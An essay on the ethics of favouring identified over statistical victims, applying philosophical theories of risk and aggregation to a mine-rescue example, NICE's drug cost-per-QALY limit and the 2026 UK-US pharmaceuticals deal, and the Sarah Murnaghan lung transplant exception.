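Caspar Hare gives a different reason to favor an identified person. Suppose you can save Alice from certain death or save whichever one of four other women would otherwise die. Saving Alice does something very good for one person. Żuradzki explains that if chance would have decided which of the four died, there may be no fact about whom the other choice saved. That choice would only have done something fairly good for each of the four, by raising her chance of survival from 75% to 100%. Hare holds that it is better to concentrate such a benefit on one person. But he limits this principle to cases where other things are equal, and says that two statistical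 people have a stronger claim than one identified person. His argument therefore does little to support rescuing a trapped person when the alternative is expected to save two lives.

### Are low chances of survival worth more to improve?

In 2012, Norman Daniels wrote about the choice between identified and statistical victims as a matter of reasonable disagreement. He holds that the concentration of risk matters in itself. The trapped person is worse off than the others because all of the risk falls on that one person. But Daniels uses this consideration only to break ties. It would give him a reason to prefer the rescue if the safety measure saved one life on average, but not here, where the measure saves two.

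Stefánsson tries to specify how much extra weight the concentration of risk should get. He proposes that a given increase in someone's chance of survival is usually worth more, morally, when the chance starts low. Suppose two patients with equal claims need the same kidney. Many people think a doctor should toss a coin. His proposal explains why, because raising one patient's chance from 0 to 50% is worth more than raising the other's from 50% to 100%.

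Stefánsson illustrates the idea by taking the square root of each person's chance of survival as its moral value. Giving the kidney straight to one patient is worth 1, while the coin toss is worth 2 × √0.5, or about 1.41. In the mine example, the rescue raises one chance from 0 to 1 and is worth 1. The safety measure raises 1,000 chances from 0.998 to 1, and its value is

1,000 × (1 − √0.998) ≈ 1.0005.

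The two options come out almost exactly equal, although one saves twice as many lives on average. This happens because the square-root curve is only half as steep at the top as it is on average.

The result depends heavily on the curve. With a fourth root, the safety measure is worth only about 0.50, half as much as the rescue. Stefánsson uses the square root only as an illustration, so the calculation can't show that two statistical lives are worth one identified life. It does show that one can give the trapped person some priority without making it absolute, which Frick can do only by adding a second principle. The priority also shrinks when everyone is in danger. If the 1,000 people had only a 25% chance of survival, raising it to 25.2% would be worth about 2.0 under the square root, twice as much as the rescue. Stefánsson considers this an advantage, because it may be unfair for a poor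 country to spend heavily on a few dying patients when most of its people face high risks.

Suppose a rescuer can reach either a lifeboat with 99 people or a lifeboat with one. On the square-root curve, the best choice is a lottery with a 0.01% chance of saving only the one, which seems wrong when the rescuer could be sure of saving 99. Stefánsson therefore concedes that the value of an increase in someone's chance of survival may begin to rise again very close to certainty, for example between 99% and 100%. But the 1,000 people in the mine example move from 99.8% to 100%. If increases are worth more in that range, the example is no longer a near tie and favors safety, and the same would hold for many measures that protect people who are already fairly safe.

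There are also doubts about whether a chance is a good in its own right. Żuradzki cites Hare's objection that someone who dies is not much better off for having had a high chance of living. He also points out that spreading chances fairly can favor unidentified people. If five men will all die unless you act, and you can save either Anthony or a random one of the other four, fairness in chances favors giving the four a 25% chance each over saving Anthony for certain. Stefánsson accepts similar results. In Nir Eyal's example of a city under bombardment, turning off one street lamp would move the next bomb from a particular house to a random one. Stefánsson would give something up to turn off the lamp, although just as many people would die.

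Matthew Adler avoids these problems by judging only how well people's lives go in the end. This is a form of welfarism, the view that the value of an outcome depends on people's well-being, and Adler gives extra weight to those whose lives go worse. A trapped miner who dies and a worker who dies in a later accident lose equally valuable lives in this example, so two expected deaths count twice as much as one. Applying the extra weight to people's prospects instead would bring back a preference for the trapped person, but Stefánsson illustrates a drawback with the example of Ann and Bob. Under one policy, a coin toss decides which of them gets a welfare level of 70 and which gets 30. Under another, it decides who gets 60 and who gets 39. The first policy gives each of them a higher expected welfare level (50 compared with 49.5). But however the coin lands, it leaves one of them at 30, while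 the worse-off person under the second policy would have 39.

### When small claims may be added up

Many people think no number of headaches can outweigh a death, but would save a large number of people from paralysis rather than one person from death. This view is called partial aggregation. In Alex Voorhoeve's version, which Francis uses, a claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The decision-maker then adds up the claims that count on each side and chooses the side with the larger total.

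A 0.2% risk of death could count in two ways. If we discount each person's loss by its probability, someone with 50 years left to live stands to lose about five weeks. Many people would consider that too little to set against a death, so the trapped person would have the stronger claim. If it matters instead that each of the 1,000 could die, their claims do count, and they add up to two expected deaths.

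Francis argues that small risks of death must count. Otherwise, a decision-maker should save a man called Ted from certain death rather than 800 people whom a lottery will pick from eight million New Yorkers, since each New Yorker faces a risk of only 1 in 10,000. He considers that plainly false. But he doesn't want to say, as an ex post contractualist might, that the lottery creates one large claim belonging to whoever loses. It would be fine to let one man take a 1-in-100-million risk of death to prevent 99 million broken fingers. If 99 million people each take that risk in the same lottery, somebody will almost certainly die, but no individual's risk has grown, so Francis sees no one to whom the new large claim could belong.

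His approach clearly favors choosing safety in the mine example. It also favors eliminating a 1-in-10,000 chance that all eight million New Yorkers die over saving 100 Texans from certain death. Protecting New York saves 800 lives in expectation, compared with 100 in Texas, but there is a 99.99% chance that it will save nobody. People who find this choice hard to accept may be inclined to give extra weight to concentrated risk after all.

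### When the victims are already determined

So far, chance has decided which of the 1,000 people die. Suppose instead that the hazard kills only people with a certain gene, as in Żuradzki's vaccine example, and that two of the 1,000 carry it. A laboratory has tested everyone but lost the file, so as far as anybody knows, each person still has a 0.2% risk.

Frick assesses risks by what the decision-maker knows, so he would still compare 1 with 0.002 and save the trapped person. But if a technician then restores the file, two people turn out to have complaints of 1 each, and most contractualist views favor saving the greater number when complaints are equally strong. Restoring the file therefore reverses the decision without changing anyone's danger.

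Rüger illustrates the point with a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either shoot at Zeta, whose box is made of ordinary glass, and kill her, or shoot at the 25 others, whose thicker glass will save their lives but leave them slightly disfigured. If full health is worth 10 and disfigurement reduces it to 9.5, contractualists will protect Zeta. In a second version, the boxes are opaque, so nobody knows who is behind the ordinary glass. Each hostage's expected welfare is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. An ex ante contractualist of Frick's kind must therefore let the person in the ordinary box die to spare 25 people a minor injury.

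Frick answers that, in the vaccine case, it matters how hard the victims are to identify. If a simple, costless test would find them, the decision-maker should treat them as identified, but there are limits to what anyone must spend on finding out. Żuradzki objects that the right decision would then depend on the state of technology, and even on how willing an official is to look. An agency could weaken people's claims by not running a test.

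Steuwer also compares individual complaints but assigns them differently. "The person with the gene" already refers to somebody, even if nobody knows who, and that person faces certain death. Steuwer calls such victims "doomed" and gives them full complaints. People whom chance will pick later are "luckless", and their complaints remain small. The table shows how the main views apply to both versions of the mine example, in which the trapped person always has a claim of 1.

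| How the view measures the claims of the 1,000 | Chance will decide who dies | Two unknown people are certain to die |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person, as far as anyone knows | 0.002 each, not added | 0.002 each, not added |
| Objective risk to each person | 0.002 each, not added | 1 each for two people |
| Square root of the objective chance of survival | 1.0005 in total | 2 in total |
| Expected deaths | 2 in total | 2 in total |

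Only the first view favors the trapped person in both versions. Steuwer's distinction has a drawback, because whether a vaccine is acceptable can depend on whether its rare deaths come from genes or from random mutations. Żuradzki finds a similar distinction in Hare's theory morally arbitrary. Many risk scores describe people whose situation is already fixed. When software gives a scan a 0.2% chance of showing a bleed, the patient either has a bleed or doesn't. Under Steuwer's distinction, a patient whose bleed the software misses is doomed, or close to it, and has a full complaint before anybody reads the scan.

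### Making the same choice again and again

A choice that looks right when made once may look different when made many times. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) discusses Derek Parfit's example in which you can give one person an extra year of life or give any number of others an extra minute each. Choosing the year seems obviously right. But if a million people take turns receiving the year, each gains one year and misses a minute every time someone else receives it. Those 999,999 minutes add up to about 1.9 years, so everyone would have been better off with the minutes.

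Suppose the choice in the mine example also recurs, in a community of 1,001 people. In each round, chance puts one member in mortal danger and the others face a 0.2% risk of death. The community can pay either to rescue that member or to remove the risk to the others. If it always pays for the rescue, each member has about a 0.2% risk of death per round. If it always pays for safety, the risk is about 0.1%, the chance of being the person left to die. Over 100 rounds, with newcomers replacing the dead, a member's risk is about 18% under the first policy and 9.5% under the second. Always favoring the identified person therefore nearly doubles every member's risk, including that of the people rescued.

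Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues against partial aggregation by imagining a choice about headaches that is repeated many times. As Wu reconstructs the argument in *Aggregation and Reductio*, it seems fine to cure one headache at a minute risk of killing someone else, but wrong to cure a vast number of headaches at the cost of one certain death. Yet someone who takes the first option often enough will end up with much the same result as the second. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, notes that running these small risks still seems permissible, even though some will surely come true in the long run.

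Wu replies that Horton's argument assumes that if each choice in a sequence is right, then so is making all of them, and so is picking their combined result over the alternative. Wu shows that these assumptions cause problems even in cases without risk. Suppose partial aggregation requires you to save 40 arms rather than two lives on Monday, 1,600 fingers rather than 80 arms on Tuesday, and one life rather than 3,200 fingers on Wednesday. Making these choices saves one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. Making the opposite choice each day would have saved twice as many of each. Wu concludes that people who accept partial aggregation must reject the assumptions, and that there are independent reasons to do so.

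### Choosing the rule before the mine collapses

Wu's reply may defend someone who faces the choices one at a time, but it is much less help to someone who sets a default. Setting a default means choosing the whole sequence at once, so whoever sets it can't treat the combined result as an accident of many separate decisions.

At that stage, most of the disagreement about the mine disappears. If any of the 1,001 people could turn out to be the one in danger, each has a 0.1% risk of death per round under a safety rule and a 0.2% risk under a rescue rule. The relevant principle, which Kowalczyk states, is ex ante Pareto. It forbids any option that gives everyone affected worse prospects than another available option. Frick's argument about vaccines also supports the safety rule, because a guardian who cared about only one member would choose it. So does Stefánsson's theory, whatever the curve,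 provided that a higher chance of survival is always better than a lower one. Francis mentions that even philosophers who refuse to add up claims might accept such a policy because it is in each person's interests beforehand. Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, likewise judges by prospects when everyone's claims align, and argues that people whose claims might later conflict can have a duty to waive them.

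It is harder to say whether the rule still holds once a particular miner is trapped. Frick requires each action, as well as the policy as a whole, to be justifiable to each person at the time. His reason is that picking people at random for dangerous medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects, but the experimenters would still have to justify themselves to the people they picked. On this view, a rule chosen in advance only postpones the identified person's claim. Steuwer applies Frick's requirement to a wartime story, possibly untrue, about bomber crews with a one-in-four chance of survival. Sending half of them on one-way missions with extra bombs would have let the other half stay at home, doubling each man's chance to one in two, but the airmen rejected the plan.

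Stefánsson instead distinguishes the loser of a fair lottery from a trapped miner. After a fair lottery for the kidney, the loser is certain to die, but the doctor shouldn't hold another lottery, because nothing has happened except the fair lottery itself. Stefánsson thinks that a mine collapse does change the strength of the miners' claims, so the trapped miner regains priority, even if the miners had drawn lots to decide who would go down that day.

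But if a community had already adopted a safety rule with collapses in mind, the trapped miner would look more like the patient who lost the lottery. Everybody knew that the rule would leave someone in this position and preferred it anyway. If being identified were enough to justify an override, the community would override the rule every time, and each member's risk would return to 0.2%. The trapped person can still make a strong case for an override by pointing to something the community didn't consider when it adopted the rule, such as a rescue that costs little. The bomber crews and the medical experiments also differ from the mine because the institution sends people to their deaths or experiments on them, whereas the safety rule only withholds a rescue. Steuwer doesn't think this difference is central, but Eyal does. If Eyal is right, a default that imposes a harm needs more justification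 in each case than one that withholds help.

The agreement in advance also depends on everyone being equally likely to be in danger. Suppose that only 100 of the 1,001 people work in the mine, and the person in mortal danger is always one of them. Each miner's risk per round is 1% under the safety rule, compared with about 0.2% under the rescue rule. For the other 901 people, the safety rule lowers the risk from 0.2% to zero. It still reduces expected deaths from two to one, but it raises each miner's risk by 0.8 percentage points to lower each outsider's by 0.2. An ex ante contractualist would side with the miners before any collapse, when all the victims are still statistical.

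Under John Harsanyi's approach, which Żuradzki also discusses, the rule's author would ignore who is a miner and imagine being equally likely to be anyone. This approach also favors the safety rule. But the miners know they are more likely to need rescuing, so the author can't honestly tell them that the rule improves their own chances. To win their agreement, the author would have to offer something else, such as higher pay or a finished ladder.

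## The rule of rescue and the price limit for NHS drugs

Health services with fixed budgets face a version of the mine problem every year. The American ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the phrase "rule of rescue" in 1986, when economists were proposing to judge medical technologies by how much health they produced for the money. Jonsen warned that this would conflict with a strong moral response to imminent death. People throw a rope to someone who is drowning, or send search parties into the snow, without first asking whether the money would save more lives elsewhere. He thought the artificial heart was a medical equivalent of these rescues. It might give some 25,000 people a year four extra years of life, to the detriment of far more patients whom nobody would notice.

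Jonsen thought the urge to rescue was morally important but could turn into a compulsion. He doubted that even a determined utilitarian could get rid of the urge, though Oregon soon tried to.

### Coby Howard and Oregon's list

In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped paying for most transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. Legislators expected this to affect about 34 patients over two years, and they extended basic care to about 1,500 people who had no coverage. Later that year Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy with leukemia, needed a bone marrow transplant that cost about $100,000. The state refused to pay. His family appealed to the public for money, but he died in December before they had raised enough. When the legislature voted, the 34 patients were statistical victims, and Coby turned out to be one of them.

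Oregon responded by trying to ration systematically. A commission ranked more than 1,600 treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in a state half as good counts as 0.5. The state would fund the list from the top down until the money ran out. In the 1990 draft, capping a tooth ranked slightly above removing an inflamed appendix. The commission put the cost of an appendectomy at $5,744 and the gain at about 47 QALYs, because the operation usually saves someone who will live for decades more. Capping a tooth cost $38 and gained about a third of a QALY. Both came to roughly $120 per QALY, so for the price of one appendectomy, the state could cap 150 teeth and produce about the same total health.

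The public found the ranking absurd, and the commission abandoned it. Its 1991 list sorted 709 treatments into 17 categories and put those that cure acute, fatal conditions at the top. David Hadorn, a physician who analysed the episode that year, argued that cost-effectiveness had conflicted with the rule of rescue, which says that people cannot stand by while an identified person's life is visibly in danger and an effective treatment exists. Another physician, David Eddy, replied that crude data and loosely defined treatments explained many of the odd rankings, so the method hadn't had a fair test.

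Hadorn's explanation fits Coby Howard's case better than it fits the list. The commissioners ranked appendectomies above dental care even though the future patients for both were equally anonymous. They seem to have refused to let many small benefits outweigh a life, and that refusal doesn't depend on knowing who will be saved.

### How the limit works

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new drugs the National Health Service must fund. Its main tool is a limit on the cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), and this limit works as a default. A committee normally recommends a drug below the limit and rejects one above it, unless it finds grounds for an exception.

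To apply the limit, the committee compares the drug with the care patients already receive and divides the extra cost by the extra QALYs. In an example from NICE, a treatment costs £10,000 more than current care and raises a patient's quality of life from 0.5 to 1 for one year. The patient gains half a QALY, so the treatment costs £20,000 per QALY. Until April 2026 the limit was £20,000 to £30,000, and this treatment would usually have met it.

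When NICE recommends a drug, the NHS must pay for it from its existing budget, so a drug that adds £10 million to the bill means £10 million less for other care. Lomas, Ochalek and Faria, in *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment*, point out that managers seldom close a whole service to find the money. Instead, they may make patients wait longer, spread staff more thinly or send people elsewhere. NICE doesn't choose these cuts and can't tell where they will fall. Patients who want the drug can give evidence to the committee, but those who will wait longer for a scan don't know that the decision affects them.

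The drug improves health overall only if it produces more health than the £10 million was already producing. The best-known estimate of that amount, from the University of York, is 773 QALYs, or one for every £12,936. A drug that costs £30,000 per QALY produces 333 QALYs for the same money, so approving it would lose more than two QALYs for each one gained. The health department draws on this research and uses a round £15,000 per QALY in its own assessments. NICE based its limit on its past decisions, without evidence of this kind.

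Lomas and colleagues explain that what people would pay for health does not affect how much health a fixed budget can buy. The Treasury's guidance values a year of healthy life at £60,000. If the public values a QALY at that amount and the NHS can produce one for £15,000, that is a good argument for giving the NHS more money, but not for spending its existing budget on drugs that cost £30,000 per QALY.

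### Where the £12,936 comes from

Nobody can trace the money spent on a particular drug to a particular canceled appointment. Karl Claxton and colleagues at York therefore compared local health authorities that spent different amounts on the same diseases. After adjusting for differences in need, they estimated how many deaths extra spending prevented and converted those prevented deaths into QALYs. They estimated an 89% probability that a QALY costs the NHS less than £20,000, and a 97% probability that it costs less than £30,000.

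The Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organisation founded by the drug industry's trade association, published a critique in 2013, mainly of the conversion. The York researchers could detect an effect on deaths in only some areas of medicine, and they had no comparable data on quality of life. They had to assume that spending reduces illness in proportion to deaths, and that it works about as well in fields such as mental health, where few patients die of the condition. OHE's economists thought these assumptions too strong to support a new limit. The York probabilities offer limited reassurance because the researchers calculated them as if the main assumptions were true.

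The critique shows that the figure is uncertain, but it gives little reason to think the true figure is as high as £30,000. Claxton and colleagues judged their estimate more likely to be too high than too low. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* (2026), which is critical of this whole line of work, notes that the York group's published estimates run from about £6,000 to £13,000, and that lower values imply larger losses. It also objects that managers with years of warning might cut their least useful services, in which case patients would lose less than the average suggests. This is possible, but the York researchers found that changes in spending affected health more where budgets were tighter, which would be surprising if managers under pressure could easily find waste to cut.

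### Exceptions for rare diseases and the end of life

NICE states in its published principles that it cannot apply the rule of rescue, which it describes as the desire to help an identifiable person in danger however much it costs. Taken literally, this is true, because NICE makes recommendations for groups of patients and always has some price limit.

Its program for very rare diseases nevertheless comes close. The limit there starts at £100,000 per QALY and rises to £300,000 for treatments with very large benefits. If £15,000 would otherwise buy one QALY of NHS care, spending at these limits means other patients lose between 7 and 20 QALYs for each one gained. NICE recommended all of the first 13 drugs it assessed in the program. The most common of the diseases affected about 250 people in the UK, and NICE expected one of the drugs to go to one new patient a year. When groups are this small,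 a committee that hears from a few families has met a sizeable share of the people who will benefit.

NICE gives a different reason for the higher limit: medicines for tiny populations are hard to develop and test. This explains why the drugs are expensive, but not why a QALY should count for more when few people share the disease. *NICE's new methods* (Charlton, Lomas and Mitchell, 2022) reports that NICE has accepted that there is no case for a weight based on rarity. The committees may not be acting on the rule of rescue, but their decisions are much like those the rule would produce.

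NICE introduced its end-of-life weighting after it was criticised in the late 2000s for rejecting several cancer drugs. From 2009 it accepted a cost of up to £50,000 per QALY for drugs that gave at least three extra months to patients with less than two years to live. Charlton and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2009 and 2011, patients given drugs approved this way gained 12,401 QALYs a year, while other patients lost 18,330 to 27,496.

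Both ends of the range correspond to spending of about £550 million a year, divided by £30,000 per QALY for the low end and £20,000 for the high end. The calculation therefore assumes that the displaced care costs as much per QALY as NICE's own limit, and the policy still loses health. At £15,000 per QALY, the loss would be about 36,700 QALYs, or three for each one gained.

In 2022 NICE replaced this weighting with one for severity, which also covers diseases that severely reduce quality of life but aren't soon fatal. NICE multiplies QALYs by 1.2 if patients lose at least 12 QALYs to their condition, or at least 85% of the healthy life they could otherwise expect. The multiplier is 1.7 if they lose at least 18 QALYs or 95%. Under the limit at the time, a drug for the most severe conditions could cost up to £51,000 per QALY.

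Charlton and colleagues object that NICE applies the multiplier only to patients who get the drug. Suppose a hospital pays for a cancer drug by cutting palliative care for people who are just as ill. NICE counts each QALY the drug produces as 1.7, but each QALY the palliative care patients lose as 1. An ethical theory that favors the worst off would count both at 1.7. NICE can't do this because it doesn't know who the losers are, so they don't get the priority their illness would otherwise give them.

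Patients can also win an override by campaigning outside the committee process. In 2016 NICE rejected Orkambi, a cystic fibrosis drug, at an estimated cost of £200,000 to £350,000 per QALY. Patients and politicians kept campaigning for it, and the NHS eventually negotiated a discount and supplied the drug. The campaign may well have forced the price down to a reasonable level, but outsiders can't check because the discount is confidential.

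### Two decades of new drugs

Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Population-health impact of new drugs*, added up the gains and losses from drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. They took the extra QALYs and extra cost per patient from NICE's documents for 183 drugs, and estimated the number of patients from sales. About 19.82 million patients received the drugs and gained 3.75 million QALYs, at an extra cost to the NHS of £75.1 billion. At £15,000 per QALY, the same money would have produced 5.00 million QALYs in existing services, so the net loss was 1.25 million QALYs.

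| Drugs for | QALYs gained (millions) | QALYs forgone (millions) | Balance (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.64 | 1.51 | −0.87 |
| Immune disorders | 1.10 | 1.71 | −0.61 |
| Heart and circulation | 0.97 | 1.07 | −0.10 |
| Everything else | 1.04 | 0.71 | +0.33 |
| All | 3.75 | 5.00 | −1.25 |

The total covers preventive drugs as well as drugs used for rescue. The largest group of patients, 7.53 million people, took drugs for the heart and circulation. Many of these drugs prevent strokes and heart attacks in people who may never have had one, so the people who benefit are statistical. Cancer drugs fit Jonsen's description better, and they account for most of the loss. Drugs for infections can also save a particular patient from imminent death, but they produced a clear gain because they were cheap relative to their benefits.

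Dividing £75.1 billion by 3.75 million gives a break-even point of about £20,000 per QALY. If the NHS needs more than that to produce a QALY, the new drugs improved health overall, and Naci and colleagues find a gain when they assume £30,000. At the original York figure of £12,936, the loss grows to about 2 million QALYs.

Other weaknesses matter less or bias the result in different directions. NICE had blacked out many of the figures, so the researchers had to fill the gaps from other sources. They left out some older drugs that may have been especially good value, and the rebates that manufacturers pay the government. But they also used the lowest cost per QALY when a committee gave several, and relied on forecasts of benefit that were often based on little evidence. Cheaper generic copies didn't change the result much, since only 35 of the 183 drugs had generic competition by 2020.

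### The limit rises

NICE's limit is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. The government confirmed the increase on 1 December 2025 and it took effect on 1 April 2026, according to *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*. In *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, OHE describes it as the first rise in 20 years.

The drug industry and the US government both pressed the UK to raise the limit. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) had campaigned for an increase, for example in *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*. In September 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs of 100% on some imported medicines (Cooban 2026, *UK-US pharma deal could lead to nearly 230,000 unnecessary deaths in England*). In December the UK agreed to raise the limit and to increase its spending on new medicines from 0.3% of GDP to at least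 0.6% within about ten years. In return the US promised three years without tariffs on British medicines.

Ministers also gave themselves the power to set the limit. Many of the 203 people and organisations that responded to a consultation feared political interference. The government answered in DHSC's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) that elected politicians should decide what share of the health budget goes to new treatments, because this is a matter of public policy. That position is reasonable, but it would be stronger if ministers had published what they expected other patients to lose as a result of the decision.

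The science ministry, DSIT (2026), estimated a short-term cost of about £1 billion in England over three years, to come from the health department's existing funds. In *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, Cross, Claxton and Hill (2026) calculated that meeting the spending target would cost the English NHS an extra £44.7 billion by the end of 2036 and lead to about 229,000 deaths that the money could otherwise have prevented, mostly from heart disease, lung disease, digestive disease and cancer.

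The health secretary, James Murray, rejected the forecast in a letter to Parliament that July (Murray, 2026). He objected that spending on new drugs would have risen anyway, that future budgets might cover the cost, and that the calculation ignored the drugs' benefits. The first objection is fair to the negotiators but doesn't help patients, who lose the same care whether or not a trade deal caused the spending. On the second, Sally Gainsbury of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that even with full Treasury funding the deal would reduce the health the NHS gets for its money (*NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*).

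The third and most serious objection is that the 229,000 deaths are a gross figure, with nothing subtracted for lives that the drugs will save or improve. If the whole £44.7 billion bought additional health at £25,000 per QALY, the bottom of the new range, patients would gain about 1.8 million QALYs, while about 3 million would be forgone at £15,000 each. The net loss would still be large, at 40% of the gross loss. It would be closer to the gross loss if much of the money went on higher prices for drugs that the NHS would have bought anyway, as Cross and colleagues expect.

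*Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* makes the same point about benefits and adds a comparison. It applies the method to recent pay rises for hospital doctors in England and gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths, a result meant to discredit the method. But a pay rise that the NHS must fund from its existing budget does displace care. The total is flawed because it leaves out what the pay rise achieves, such as ending strikes and keeping doctors in their jobs. The comparison therefore supports subtracting benefits from the estimate, but not ignoring displaced care.

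The gains are much easier to see than the losses. NICE had predicted that the new limit would add three to five medicines a year, and Murray could already point to nine, including treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and for a brain tumor that affects children as young as 12. In November the ABPI estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit, as Marshall (2026) reported in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*. No official body has published a count of the patients who will lose. The National Audit Office has begun preliminary inquiries into the deal's cost, according to UA.News' *UK National Audit Office to examine US drug deal*.

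### Solidarity, reassurance and the worst off

The argument so far depends on a QALY being equally valuable whoever gets it. Defenders of the rule of rescue deny this, or say that a rescue does good that QALYs don't measure.

One such good is reassurance. The philosopher John McKie and the economist Jeff Richardson suggested in 2003 that people benefit from living in a society that won't abandon them in an emergency, even if they never need rescuing. The benefit wouldn't have to be large, because the 1.25 million QALYs lost between 2000 and 2020 come to only eight or nine days of healthy life per person when spread across the population of England. Many people might give up that much health to be confident that the NHS would not refuse them a drug when they were dying.

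But few of them know they bear this loss. In 2025 NICE commissioned four workshops with members of the public, and 23 people attended all four. Very few had realised that a NICE recommendation comes with no extra money, and NICE reports that learning this significantly changed their views. Many came to think that the severity weighting should be used rarely and for highly effective treatments. Reassurance is a weak basis for policy if it fades once people learn what they give up for it. The loss is also uneven, since a patient whose cancer goes undiagnosed for months loses far more than nine days.

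Another defense of the rule of rescue appeals to solidarity. A community that lets a known person die for lack of money seems to tell everyone that its members are expendable, and Oregon's treatment of Coby Howard struck many people that way. In 2006 most of NICE's Citizens Council, a panel of members of the public, wanted to allow for rescue in exceptional cases, but NICE declined. But solidarity extends to every member of the community. The community also lets down someone who dies on a waiting list, and it would be odd if it owed that person less because their case wasn't publicized. There is also the ex ante argument that people who don't yet know what illness they will get have reason to prefer the rule that saves more health.

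The best case for paying above the limit is that some patients are much worse off than others, and the public partly agrees. Many workshop participants accepted from the start that treatments for severe conditions should get extra weight, but they didn't extend this to every dying patient. Most opposed extra weight for drugs that prolong the lives of older people near death. An earlier survey by the NICE Decision Support Unit found no evidence that people on average would accept less total health to put end-of-life patients first. Workshop participants were keener on giving extra weight to treatments that stop a condition from becoming severe, which mostly help people who are still statistical victims.

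Priority for the worst off can justify a good deal of what NICE has done. If the QALYs of people who received new drugs between 2000 and 2020 deserved a third more weight than those of the people who lost out, the gains and losses would balance. That is well within the range of NICE's severity multipliers. But the weight would have to be about 2.4 for cancer drugs and about 3 for the end-of-life policy, and NICE's highest multiplier is 1.7. Extra weight for severity is also justified only if the people who lost care were less ill than those who gained it, and some of them must have had cancer too.

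## Organ allocation formulas and the patients who win exceptions

When a patient wins an exception to an organ allocation formula, the patients who lose out are on the same waiting list. If the exception gets the patient a pair of lungs, a computer could identify the person who was next in line. By contrast, when the NHS pays for an expensive drug, nobody can trace the patients who lose care as a result. The person who was next in line for the lungs may get another pair later, but then someone else has to wait. As long as the supply of organs stays the same, the loss passes down the list until it reaches someone who dies, becomes too ill for surgery or waits longer. The exception does more good than harm only if the patient who wins it gains more than the others lose.

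### Sarah Murnaghan and the under-12 rule

In May 2013 Sarah Murnaghan, a ten-year-old from Pennsylvania with cystic fibrosis, had waited about 18 months for new lungs. She had been in hospital for three months and probably had only weeks to live. Children her age had priority for lungs from child donors, but those are scarce. Her family's lawyers said the supply of adult lungs, which surgeons can cut down to fit a child, was 50 times larger.

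The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) runs the national waiting list under a federal contract. Under its "under-12 rule", a child under 12 could receive adult lungs only if the adults and teenagers in the region had refused them, even if the child was sicker (Courthouse News, 2013).

The rule arose because OPTN's formula, the lung allocation score, ranked only patients aged 12 and over. OPTN didn't use the score for younger children because only about 20 of them were usually waiting, too few to show whether it worked for them. OPTN gave them one of two priority levels instead, so the software had no common scale for comparing a ten-year-old with an adult.

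Sarah's parents learned of the rule in late May, and politicians took up her case. Kathleen Sebelius, the US health secretary, declined to intervene personally and said that three other children in the same hospital were just as sick, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge rules temporarily for Pa. girl who needs lung*. On 5 June the parents sued Sebelius, and within hours a federal judge, Michael Baylson, ordered the government to suspend the rule for Sarah for ten days. One of her doctors had testified that children aged 5 to 11 with diseases also found in adults now did about as well with adult lungs as adults did. The order let Sarah compete with adults on the basis of her condition, and Baylson stressed that it did not require a transplant.

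The software had no setting for this, so OPTN created a second entry for Sarah with a false birth date to make the system treat her as a 12-year-old. It kept her real entry so that she didn't lose her priority for children's lungs. The next day 11-year-old Javier Acosta, whose brother had died waiting for lungs and who was a patient in the same hospital, won the same exception, as Lupkin (2013) reported in *Girl Prompts Small Change to Organ Transplant Policy*.

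On 10 June OPTN's executive committee held an emergency meeting. It kept the rule but allowed hospitals to ask a national review board to treat a particular child as an adolescent. Two days later Sarah received a pair of adult lungs. Courthouse News reported that it was unclear whether she had reached the top of the list or the donor had designated the lungs for her. The lungs failed, and surgeons gave her a second pair, which worked. She was home by August. The people next in line for those two pairs remained anonymous.

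### What happened to the other children

East Idaho News' *How Many Children Benefited from Lung Transplant Rule Tweak?* (2014) followed up on the 11 children who won exceptions. By mid-March 2014, five had received transplants. Only Sarah got adult lungs. Three got lungs from child donors, for which they already had priority, and one got lungs from a teenager and might have received them under the old rules too.

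These numbers don't show that the exceptions were useless to the other ten. George Mallory, who ran the lung transplant program at Texas Children's Hospital, said nobody knew how many adult lungs those patients' doctors had turned down. Surgeons sometimes treat adult lungs as a last resort for a child because they are harder to transplant.

Mallory supported the exceptions and thought they would hardly affect adults. Perhaps ten pairs of adult lungs a year would go to children, which he called "a drop in the bucket" compared with nearly 2,000 adult lung transplants. About 1,700 people were waiting at the time, so losing ten pairs would lower the average patient's chance of a transplant by about 0.6 percentage points. Nobody would notice a change that small, but it still adds up to ten transplants. The case for giving those lungs to children therefore depends on children gaining at least as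 much from them as adults would.

### Thin evidence and the fear of lawsuits

OPTN's ethics committee warned that judges and politicians see one candidate's situation and may miss considerations that affect the whole list. It added that if patients learned that lawsuits could get them organs, the public might lose trust in the system, with "unintended and lethal consequences". Unequal access to lawyers and reporters makes this worry more serious. Nobody from the adult list was a party to the Murnaghans' case, and the adults on it couldn't have known which of them the order might displace.

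The family argued that OPTN had written the rule in 2004 without enough data to rank children by need, and that the rule served no purpose. They said it penalized a dying child for her age while adults who could wait longer went ahead of her. Stuart Sweet, a lung specialist who had helped write the rules for children, replied that doctors couldn't accurately compare how ill children and adults were, and that children did better with lungs of the right size.

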